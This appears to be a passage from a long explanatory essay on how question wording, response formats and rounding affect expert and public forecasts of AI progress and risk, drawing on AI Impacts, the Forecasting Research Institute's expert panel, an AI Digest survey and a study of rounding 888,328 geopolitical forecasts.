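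Grace and colleagues don't know why the forecasts for occupations are so much later than those for tasks. They caution that the questions differed in more than those two words, since only the people who forecast tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. In the 2024 preprint of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues add that people may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". People may also have assumed, despite the instructions, that employers would have to adopt the machines.

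The questions also came in different contexts. People forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers before they forecast it for all occupations. They also named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, and said when machines would be able to do it. Someone who has just said that this occupation will take 80 years can't consistently say that all occupations will take 40. The people who forecast tasks didn't have to think of a hard case first, so they may have pictured typical tasks and overlooked the most difficult ones.

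If that explains the gap, people may have considered the later date more carefully. But thinking about examples can also mislead people, especially if they choose the examples badly. Computer and mathematical work was the kind of occupation people most often named as one of the last to be automated, with 91 answers.

AI Impacts could separate these explanations by asking half of the people who forecast tasks to name the hardest task before they answer. Until someone does so, we can't attribute the 69-year difference to replacing "tasks" with "occupations", though we can attribute the difference between 17 and 34 years to the form of the question.

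Readers usually hear about only one of the two dates. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave at least one of the forecasts. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one also gave the much later date for occupations. He therefore recommends a single headline forecast that gives the two questions equal weight. His preferred method, which takes the median person's probability for each year, gives a 20% chance that all tasks or occupations will be automated by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

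This prevents people from picking the date they like, but it also hides how heavily the answers depend on the question. Adamczewski acknowledges that purists might call expert opinion on this subject unstable, and he recommends showing how much people disagree. For 2048, the middle half of respondents gave answers from 1% to 60%. Some of that range comes from combining answers to different forms of the question and about different milestones.

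### Five boxes instead of a number

Not every question in the 2023 survey required a number. One concerned whether users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for the systems' choices. People chose from five verbal answers, each with a range of probabilities beside it:

| Answer | Range | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 26% |
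| Unlikely | 10–40% | 35% |
| Even odds | 40–60% | 20% |
| Likely | 60–90% | 15% |
| Very likely | Above 90% | 5% |

These coarse ranges lose a lot of detail. The mean credence could be anywhere from about 25%, if everyone were at the bottom of the range they chose, to about 47%, if everyone were at the top. Someone at 11% and someone at 39% both count as "unlikely", although the second thinks the event is more than three times as likely.

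The printed ranges at least give the words a shared meaning. Without them, a reader couldn't tell whether "unlikely" meant 35% or 5%, and respondents would probably have meant different things by it. The boxes also record the views of people whom a 90% threshold would exclude. Only 31% of respondents were more than 90% sure either way, and about five in six of them expected that users would not be able to know the true reasons. Counting only their answers would have shown a large majority on one side and left out the other 69% of respondents, most of whom were much less certain.

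These buckets are also less useful for comparing forecasts over time. If a respondent's credence fell from 38% to 12%, her answer would still be "unlikely", but a fall from 11% to 9% would change it to "very unlikely". And because the answers cover only one date, nobody can fit a curve to them.

### A prize problem 24 years early

Most of the surveys' forecasts are still unresolved, but there is an early result in mathematics. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues report that the combined 2023 forecast gave AI an even chance of solving long-standing open problems in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by about 2050. Alpöge announced Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, in November 2026, three years after the survey. Williams reported that independent mathematicians confirmed within a day that the proof's steps were valid.

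The same proof probably also meets a second milestone. Respondents gave AI an even chance of being able, within 22 years, to prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish, and such a journal would surely publish a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The two errors are related, because anyone who underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics was likely to be wrong about both.

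Although the median was 27 years, respondents may still have thought three years was possible. If the combined forecast were a single gamma curve with the same shape as Iris's, the chance within the first three years would be about 3%. The real figure was probably higher, because the forecast averaged many people's curves and some of them would have risen sooner. The surprise counts against the forecasts for mathematics, but one surprise can't show that the whole survey was badly calibrated.

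Because the fixed-probability form produces earlier dates, it will look better whenever AI progresses faster than people expected, as it did on this milestone, and worse whenever AI progresses more slowly. A fair test would score the probabilities from both halves of the survey on many milestones, including some that had not arrived. The anonymised answers are public, and the 2023 survey covered 39 tasks. The combined forecast gave most of them at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years, so by 2033 there should be enough outcomes to make the comparison worthwhile.

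The definition of "feasible" will make some of those outcomes hard to judge. A task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year, even if none chooses to. A successful demonstration shows that a task is feasible, but a task can also be feasible without having been demonstrated. If no robot has installed the wiring in a new house by 2033, a forecaster who predicted that this would be feasible by then may still have been right.

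## An expert panel on AI and the wording of its questions

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting and runs large surveys, decides in advance how it will settle each question, to avoid disputes over what counts. Since June 2025 it has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks the same people five or six questions roughly every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys, or waves. The 339 experts who completed at least one wave were 76 computer scientists, 76 people who work in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. The same questions go to 60 "superforecasters", who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments, and to about 1,400 members of the American public.

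Experts earn $2,000 for a full year, with prizes for accurate forecasts and good written explanations. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey. Several panellists skip questions because they have inside information, not because they feel unsure, and this may remove some of the best-informed answers.

The people who agreed to take part also differ from those the institute invited. Only 8% worked at a leading AI laboratory, compared with 18% of those invited, and 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14%. When Murphy and colleagues weight the answers to correct for this, the results barely change.

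### Quartiles and levels

When the outcome is a quantity, panellists usually give three values, which they think the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. The scoring rule is proper, meaning that panellists get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe. For the lowest value, the rule penalises each unit too high three times as much as each unit too low, so a panellist should expect to score best with the value she thinks has a 25% chance of being too high.

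The outer two values enclose a 50% interval, so panellists don't have to think about rare outcomes as Carlini's readers did. But this leaves their views on those outcomes unknown. Murphy and colleagues estimate the rest of each person's distribution by fitting a curve to the three answers, and warn that the curve may be less reliable at the extremes.

The experts estimated what share of American work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. Their median central estimate was 18%. Their median lower and upper values were 9% and 28%, a range that shows how unsure a typical expert was. The middle half of their central estimates covered almost the same range, 9% to 30%, which shows how much the experts disagreed. Across all the questions where both could be measured, individual uncertainty and disagreement each accounted for about half of the total variation. Asking each expert for a single number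 would have captured only the disagreement.

Other questions ask for probabilities over a set of levels. One uses the "technological Richter scale", from a book by the forecaster Nate Silver, which ranks inventions by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade (such as credit cards), level 8 is a technology of the century (such as electricity), and level 10 is an event like the rise of humans. Panellists divide 100% among six levels that AI might reach by 2040. The institute considers the question too subjective to score, so it rewards thoughtful explanations instead.

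The institute asked this question in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026. Among experts who answered both times, the average expected level rose only slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06, while the share who thought level 8 was most likely rose from 38% to 53%. If the institute had asked people to tick one level, it would have seen the rise in that share but not how little the average expected level had changed.

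### What "AGI by 2050" leaves out

The spring 2026 wave also included a two-part question about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines it as a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

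Panellists first gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then assumed this would happen and forecast when. The median expert gave an 80% chance that it would happen and, assuming it did, a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

Splitting the question helps people such as Jon, who doubt that a milestone will ever arrive. He can answer 30% to the first part and then give the dates he would expect if the milestone does arrive.

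But the dates then mean little without the first answer. To get the overall chance of AGI by a given year, one multiplies the two parts:

P(by year t) = P(before 2100) × P(by year t, if before 2100).

| By | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The panel gave an 80% chance that the milestone will arrive this century and, if it does, a 50% chance that it will arrive by 2050. Together, these answers give a 40% chance by 2050, although a reader would naturally take the institute's heading, "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", to mean an even chance. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the answers for 2050 and 2065, so a straight line between them gives 2057 or 2058. This later date is the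 fairer comparison with AI Impacts' forecast of 2047, from its 2023 survey of researchers, because that forecast did not assume that the milestone would arrive this century. The two definitions still differ.

The gap is much wider for someone more doubtful. If Kim thinks there is a 50% chance that the panel will agree before 2100, and gives the same dates as the median expert, her overall chance of agreement is 25% by 2050 and doesn't reach 50% until 2100.

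The table is also an approximation, because it multiplies two medians that may come from different people. Suppose three experts give chances of 80%, 50% and 90% for the first part, and 20%, 50% and 90% for 2050 in the second. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each expert's own two answers gives 16%, 25% and 81%, with a median of 25%. The institute has each person's answers, so it could multiply them person by person and publish the result.

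Finally, forecasters are predicting when the panellists will agree that AGI has arrived. That date will be later than AGI's arrival if the panel is slow to recognise it, and earlier if the panel is easily impressed.

### A share of votes or a probability

A question from the first wave also depended on the panel's future opinion, and it caused much more trouble. It described three scenarios for AI by the end of 2030. In the "slow progress" scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can load and unload a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help. In the "rapid progress" scenario, no freelance software engineer can outperform AI, and a single AI agent can write a novel good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. The "moderate progress" scenario is in between.

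Panellists had to predict what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 28% for the slow scenario and 23% for the rapid one. Murphy and colleagues first reported these figures as probabilities, so the average expert appeared to see a 23% chance of rapid progress.

Bouchard (2025) criticised the question that November in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. Her first objection was that even the slowest scenario described progress she considered close to AGI, and respondents could not choose anything slower. She worried that this would anchor respondents and make them expect more progress than they otherwise would.

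Murphy replied that a world with less progress would still match the slow scenario best, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Another commenter, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, pointed out that experts had given the slow scenario only 28%, and would presumably have given it more if they had thought it wildly ambitious. Bouchard answered that someone could also have cited a high figure as evidence that the wording hadn't misled people, and that only asking the question in two ways would show how much the wording mattered. She was right about the need to ask in two ways, because nobody could have inferred the 69-year gap between "tasks" and "occupations" in the AI Impacts survey from the answers about tasks alone.

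Her second complaint was that the report had dropped the words "best matching" from its results, and Murphy quickly agreed to restore them. The third took longer to settle. Bouchard argued that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. If an election forecaster predicts that a candidate will win 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning might be 70% or 90%, but not 55%. Similarly, a panellist who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" and one who is 99% sure of it would both answer 30%.

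The blogger titotal then worked out how much the two numbers could differ. He distinguished three questions: how likely rapid progress is, how likely the panel is to choose "rapid" more often than any other option, and what share of the panel will choose it. The institute had asked the third question, described it in a footnote as the second, and reported the answers as if they were answers to the first.

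A simplified version of his example shows the difference. Leo has a credence of 23% in rapid progress. He expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. The share he should expect on average is

0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% = 35%.

The institute scores single estimates by their squared error, so Leo's best answer is 35%. If it scored them by absolute error, his best answer would be 20%, because that is the share he expects in the more likely case. He should not report his credence of 23% under either rule.

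One can also run the calculation backwards and ask what credence in rapid progress would lead someone to answer 23%:

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing "rapid" if it isn't | Credence behind an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 85% | 20% | 5% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

In the first row, the whole panel sees what happened and agrees about it, so the answer equals the credence. One of Bouchard's examples fits this row. She asked what someone should say if they see a 51% chance of unmistakably rapid progress and a 49% chance of none. Under squared error, the best answer is 51%, even though the actual share will be either 100% or 0%. So the question can recover a probability only if the panel will be unanimous and the respondent knows how to answer.

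Probably few respondents worked this out, since the question came with more than three pages of scenarios. One of the panel's own forecasters had cited the 23% to Bouchard as a reason for her to change her mind, then found that he had misread the question as asking for the chance that a scenario would get the most votes.

By 2 December, the institute had corrected the report, which now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say that AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. If respondents answered in the way the scoring rule rewards, this figure is the average expert's probability that a panellist picked at random in 2030 will choose "rapid". It doesn't mean that experts see a 23% chance of rapid progress, or that 23% of experts expect it. If some respondents gave their own probability of rapid progress while others predicted votes, the average mixes answers to different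 questions and has no exact meaning.

The institute had a good reason for the format. People may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, which would make a plain probability of "rapid progress" impossible to score, but the institute can count the panel's votes. Its researchers also argued that asking about the panel separates a stubborn person's own view from what she expects her colleagues to conclude. titotal accepted the first point and suggested asking for both the respondent's own probability and a prediction about the panel, which the institute can score. He also stressed that this was one question out of 18 and that the mistake did not undermine the rest of the report.

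In a later wave, in May and June 2026, panellists estimated the chance that by 2100 there will be an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. To combine these into one overall figure, a reader needs the probability of each scenario and can't get it from the 28% and 23%.

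### One in 20 or one in 15 million

The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow, so experts on the panel are willing to answer in fractions of a percent. Members of the public may find this harder, and the institute had evidence in 2023 that the difficulty can change an answer enormously.

The institute surveyed 912 college graduates about the risk of human extinction by 2100. When they answered in percentages, the median was 5%, or 1 in 20. In a follow-up, the institute asked people from the same sample to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance", after showing them examples such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of being killed by lightning. The median fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

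People who think of percentages as whole numbers have no option between 0% and 1%. Someone who considers extinction possible but extremely unlikely may not want to say zero, so she says 1%, or perhaps 5%. If she actually believes the chance is one in a million, 1% is 10,000 times too high. Rounding can distort estimates of rare events this much, but it hardly matters when someone rounds 47% to 50%.

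The test doesn't show that the lower figures are the true ones. The institute changed both the format and the examples, and a list that includes very unlikely events could lower people's answers just as percentages raise them. The institute could separate the two effects by showing the same examples as percentages. The follow-up also included no experts or superforecasters, who probably have firmer views and more practice with small probabilities.

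Averaging the two formats doesn't help either, though it might for two sets of dates. The ordinary average of 1 in 20 and 1 in 15 million is about 1 in 40. The geometric average, which treats every tenfold difference equally, is about 1 in 17,000. The answer would depend on which average we chose, so we can learn very little from the survey about how likely these people think extinction is.

### Forecasts that events have overtaken

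Some of the panel's forecasts have already proved wrong. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, matching the 2030 forecast about five years early.

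A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems. The forecast of 14% for 2026 amounts to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five, so the whole error was about three problems. Earlier models had each solved at most one problem, but together they had solved three different ones. The experts were too cautious, but a test this small exaggerates sudden jumps.

One result in mathematics also came sooner than most of the experts expected. The median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2030, and 60% by 2040. As Yates and Williams reported, Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Murphy and colleagues will count a solution only once the Clay Mathematics Institute, which set the problems, credibly reports one. If it does so by the end of 2030, an answer of 20% will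 get a Brier score of 0.64 and an answer of 50% will get 0.25. A quarter of the experts said 50% or more. Some of them may have had good reasons and others may have meant "no idea", but the same answer gets the same score either way.

Forecasts of task length need more careful reading. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the longest software tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, measuring length by the time a skilled person needs. The panel's forecasts all use an 80% success rate. In spring 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours, the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the public expected 3 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was above the public's forecast and only 18 minutes short of the experts', with more than seven months of the year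 left.

The experts also gave an even chance that a model would manage eight-hour tasks at 80% success by 2030, while superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. METR has since reported tasks of up to 27 hours at 50% success, on a new and harder set of tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). A model can handle much longer tasks if it is allowed to fail half of them, so this result doesn't show whether any model has reached eight hours at 80%.

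Not every forecast has been too slow. The median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030. Their share was about 0.27% at baseline, when Waymo was giving 250,000 rides a week. By November 2026, Waymo was giving more than half a million a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). If the total number of ride-hailing trips is about the same, the share is still around 0.5%.

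The word "initial" mattered in another forecast. In the wave on major risks, experts gave an even chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after that survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute didn't count this, because the models had already been released.

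### A year of forecasts from 421 volunteers

Most of the panel's questions won't have answers for years, but AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran a survey that covered only 2025. Epoch AI analysed the results with the organisers. The 421 respondents came mainly through social media and a newsletter. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they expected much faster progress than LEAP's experts did.

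| Question about the end of 2025 | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
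| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecasts did well on the benchmarks, except for Cybench. Some of them are less impressive than the early values make them look, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the FrontierMath score to 24% and the SWE-Bench score to 71.7% while the survey was still open.

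The revenue forecast was much too low, partly because the question gave an outdated starting figure. That figure, $4.7 billion, used an OpenAI number from August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would give about $22 billion from the correct starting point, so the outdated figure explains less than half of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was nearly fivefold.

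The median forecast for public concern was more than three times the result. The analysis suggests that perhaps people "didn't put too much thought into the exact numbers" and chose round ones such as 1% or 2% to mean that concern would grow but stay small. That is plausible, because the quantity being forecast was below 1%. Someone who expected concern to rise by half, to 0.6%, and rounded to the nearest percent would have forecast that it would more than double. But nobody asked respondents how they had chosen their numbers, and some gave reasons for expecting a surge, such as job losses.

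The survey also asked for the probability that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose, and OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion. The average Brier score of those medians is 0.26, almost the same as the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Three related events can't show much about skill, but they show how well an uninformative answer can score.

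Respondents could add an 80% interval to their forecasts of quantities. The intervals contained the result 87% of the time for SWE-Bench and RE-Bench, 70% for Cybench and 58% for revenue. Across all seven quantities, they did so about 77% of the time, which is much closer to the stated confidence than in most of the laboratory experiments. The questions covered only one year and most came with recent figures, which must have helped. But fewer than four in ten of the people who answered each question gave a usable interval, and those who did may well have been the more careful forecasters.

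## What rounding did to 888,328 geopolitical forecasts

In 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior officers in the US armed forces, assessed a plan for Cuban exiles to land at the Bay of Pigs and overthrow Fidel Castro. Among themselves, they put the chance of success at about 30%. In their written report, they told President Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The report's author, Brigadier General David Gray, expected people to take this to mean "not too good". Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable and authorised the invasion. Gray later concluded that his vague wording had helped cause a strategic blunder.

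Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) begin *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* with this story. Kennedy misread the phrase, but he would have lost some information even if he and Gray had agreed on its meaning, because "a fair chance" covers a range of probabilities. Friedman and colleagues measured how much accuracy forecasts lose to this imprecision. They excluded misunderstandings like Kennedy's, so their figures probably understate the harm that vague words do in practice.

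### Turning a vocabulary into bins

American intelligence reports express uncertainty in several ways. Verbs such as "we assess" and "we judge" imply only that a claim is probably true, so they divide the scale from 0% to 100% into two bins. Low, moderate and high confidence divide it into three. Confidence is supposed to describe how good the evidence is, so an analyst can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but many analysts use it to mean probability. Official guidelines also list terms, from "remote" to "almost certain", that divide the scale into seven bins.

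Analysts don't always use the most precise language they have for probability. A 2017 report on Russian interference in the 2016 US presidential election included a guide to fourteen probability terms in seven groups, but used none of them in its key judgments. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that President Putin had wanted to help Donald Trump win, and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence".

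To find out what such vocabularies cost, Friedman and colleagues took numerical forecasts and replaced each one with the midpoint of its bin:

| Vocabulary | 12% becomes | 57% becomes | 97% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbs (two bins) | 25% | 75% | 75% |
| Confidence levels (three bins) | 17% | 50% | 83% |
| Probability words (seven equal bins) | 7% | 50% | 93% |

The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The agency asked questions such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date or China's economy would grow faster than a given rate. Friedman and colleagues used forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions from the 1,832 volunteers who had made at least 25 forecasts in a tournament year. The project randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams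 and gave some of them an hour of training in probability. Each year, the project named the top 2% of its forecasters "superforecasters".

Friedman and colleagues calculated Brier scores before and after rounding. People who answer the same question tend to be right or wrong together, so they averaged the scores for each question and treated the data as 380 observations, not 888,328.

### What each vocabulary cost

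The table gives the mean percentage by which rounding raised, and so worsened, the Brier score on a question. The median is in brackets.

| Forecasters | Mean score before rounding | Two bins | Three bins | Seven equal bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.153 | 31.4% (22.1%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 1.9% (1.2%) |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 15.0% (9.9%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 0.5% (0.2%) |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.136 | 48.6% (30.1%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 3.3% (2.4%) |
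| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 562.0% (141.7%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 40.4% (10.2%) |

The superforecasters' mean percentage increases are so large partly because their original scores were so low. If they all give an event a 5% chance and it doesn't happen, their score is 0.0025. If rounding to two bins changes the 5% to 25%, the score rises to 0.0625, an increase of 2,400%. A few questions like this can pull up the mean, so the medians are a better guide. On the median question, rounding to three bins still worsened superforecasters' scores by more than 50%.

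Most people lost very little accuracy when their forecasts were rounded into seven bins. We can see why if we suppose that someone is perfectly calibrated and her credences are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Her Brier score averages 1/6, and rounding to B equal bins adds 1/(12B²), a proportional increase of 1/(2B²). That is 12.5% for two bins, 5.6% for three, 1% for seven and 0.5% for ten. The mean increases for untrained people working alone were similar. Superforecasters lost much more because they could often justify forecasts close to 0% or 100%, which are far from the middle of a wide bin.

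The volunteers also rounded when they could choose their own numbers. Multiples of ten made up 49% of their forecasts, and other multiples of five made up 25%. But about a quarter were not multiples of five, compared with around one in 80 answers to the Health and Retirement Study's question about an economic depression.

### Easy questions, distant dates and another score

Friedman and colleagues divided the probability scale into seven equal bins and checked each separately, because their results would matter much less if precision helped only with easy questions, such as whether a president who looked secure would still be in office next week. Rounding made superforecasters less accurate in every bin, with average losses ranging from 1.8% in the middle bin to 85.8% in the bins at either end. For forecasters as a whole, the average loss was between 1.3% and 4.3% in every bin.

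Rounding the most extreme forecasts, however, slightly improved the whole group's score on the median question. The improvement was 7.5% with the logarithmic score. Forecasts of exactly 0% or 100% made up 19% of the data, and some of them were wrong. Moving a mistaken 0% to 7% avoids a very heavy penalty. But superforecasters typically lost accuracy in every bin under the logarithmic score too.

On average, forecasters made their forecasts 76 days before the question closed. Friedman and colleagues excluded the easiest forecasts, those of at most 5% or at least 95% made in a question's last two weeks, and split the rest into three groups by the time left until the question closed. The results were similar in each group. *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2015), an earlier version of the study with 764,448 forecasts, reports that rounding reduced accuracy less for forecasts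 made more than 83 days ahead, but that rounding to two or three bins still reduced it by a sizeable amount.

### Seven points in the middle and seven near the end

Suppose Mia has good reason for a credence of 97% but reports 90%, and has equally good reason for a credence of 57% but reports 50%. Both reports are seven points too low, and each adds the square of that gap, 0.0049, to her expected Brier score. Under the logarithmic score, reporting x instead of p adds an expected loss of

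p ln(p/x) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − x)),

and the two reports cost very different amounts:

| Credence | Report | Added to Brier score | Added to logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 50% | 0.0049 | 0.010 |
| 97% | 90% | 0.0049 | 0.037 |
| 99.9% | 92.9% | 0.0049 | 0.068 |

The logarithmic score better reflects what matters to someone who has to prepare for the event not happening. Saying 50% instead of 57% raises Mia's stated chance that it won't happen from 43% to 50%, while saying 90% instead of 97% more than triples it, from 3% to 10%. Even under the Brier score, the same 0.0049 raises her expected score by 2% at 57% and by 17% at 97%.

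Bins near certainty therefore need to be narrower than those in the middle. "Above 90%", the top answer in AI Impacts' question about whether users could know an AI system's reasons, covers both a one-in-eleven chance of being wrong and a one-in-a-million chance. In 2015 the US Director of National Intelligence adopted seven unequal bins, in which "almost certain" means 95% to 99%. These reduced the superforecasters' average loss from 40.4% to 6.1%. But narrow bins at the ends leave wider ones elsewhere. According to the 2015 version of the study, the new bins made forecasts worse on 72% of questions, compared with 68% for equal bins, although the average loss was smaller.

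All this assumes that Mia's 97% is accurate. If events to which she gives 97% happen only 90% of the time, rounding to 90% improves her expected logarithmic score by 0.053, which is more than rounding lowers it when 97% is accurate. A wide top bucket therefore hurts good forecasters but reduces the penalty for overconfidence. Someone who records the exact number can correct for overconfidence later, once there are enough outcomes to measure it.

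### The case for staying vague

Rounding away the differences between forecasts such as 60% and 70% made the tournament forecasts consistently worse, so those differences were not pure noise. This counts against the strong form of the view that foreign policy is too complex for fine distinctions, at least for events a few months away. Many people who study the subject hold that view because a small change in circumstances can completely alter the outcome. The economist John Maynard Keynes wrote of such matters, "We simply do not know." General James Mattis, whom Friedman and colleagues quote, argued in 2008 that "it is not scientifically possible to predict the outcome of an action".

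The worry that numbers suggest false rigour is harder to dismiss, because the rounding study measured how accurate the forecasts were and not how readers reacted to them. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction", and fears that numbers will make a gut feeling look exact. The National Intelligence Council said in 2007 that it avoided numerical ratings because they "would imply more rigor than we intend". Even if a number is slightly more accurate than a word, it could do more harm if readers trust it too much.

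Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger argument about AI in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They say that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with similar past events or a reliable theory. Forecasters of asteroid strikes have both, because scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to estimate how often large ones occur. Since forecasters have neither for human extinction caused by AI, they consider any number a guess. They also think a government owes people better reasons than a guess when it imposes burdens on them, for instance by restricting open AI models.

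Guesses about the chance that AI will cause human extinction vary widely. In a 2022 tournament on existential risk, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. People also interpret the same number differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as optimistic about technology because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that was about a thousand times too high to count as optimism.

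A good track record can't settle whom to believe either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is identical except that she never forecasts below 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take around a hundred million forecasts for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of getting the better logarithmic score, and around a trillion for the Brier score.

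That comparison would need fewer questions if both forecasters answered the same ones, because most of the luck would cancel out. Roughly 100,000 would then be enough under either score. Only about 1,000 of those would have a true probability below 1%, so a tournament of only very unlikely events could be much shorter. But it would still need far more questions than the 380 in the rounding study, and nobody could be sure that skill at forecasting other rare events carries over to extinction.

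These are good reasons not to base a law on someone's 3%, but not to replace the 3% with "unlikely", which rests on the same evidence and is harder to challenge. One reader replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that anyone who can't estimate the risk can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for such events can be useful for policy.

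Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful about milestones, because forecasters can build a relevant record. But they worry that people make a milestone checkable by making it less important. They agreed with Metaculus's 96% forecast of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but only because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams.

### A precise number and how far it might move

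In *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* (2020), Gregory Lewis offers a way to give a precise forecast without sounding sure of it. Suppose he thinks there is a 12% chance that the UN will declare a famine in South Sudan this year, but he has barely looked into it. He could say "about 10%" or "pretty unlikely" to show that he is guessing. He would rather say 12% and add that he would expect his estimate to move by about 6 percentage points if he spent another five hours on the question.

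He calls this second piece of information resilience, and it is separate from probability. Someone may give a 50% chance that a coin will land heads and a 50% chance that it is before noon in a town she has never heard of. More research will hardly change the first estimate, but a few seconds online will move the second to nearly 0% or 100%. A confidence threshold can't distinguish resilient forecasts from fragile ones either, because a 95% forecast passes whether a month's research would barely change it or an hour's would change it a lot.

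Further research could move Lewis's estimate 6 points in either direction. If he expects it to raise the estimate on average, he should raise it now. So he might think he is equally likely to end up at 6% or 18%, and 12% is still the best number to use if he has to decide today. Rounding to 10% lowers the estimate by a sixth, and the error carries through if he multiplies the result by other estimates to work out what famine prevention is worth.

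Lewis also wrote that rounding to the nearest 10% loses half the information, which is true if one counts digits. A commenter objected that the first digit matters far more than the second, and Lewis agreed. The commenter's point fits the Brier arithmetic, since rounding to ten bins worsens the Brier score by only about 0.5% for a forecaster whose predictions are evenly spread.

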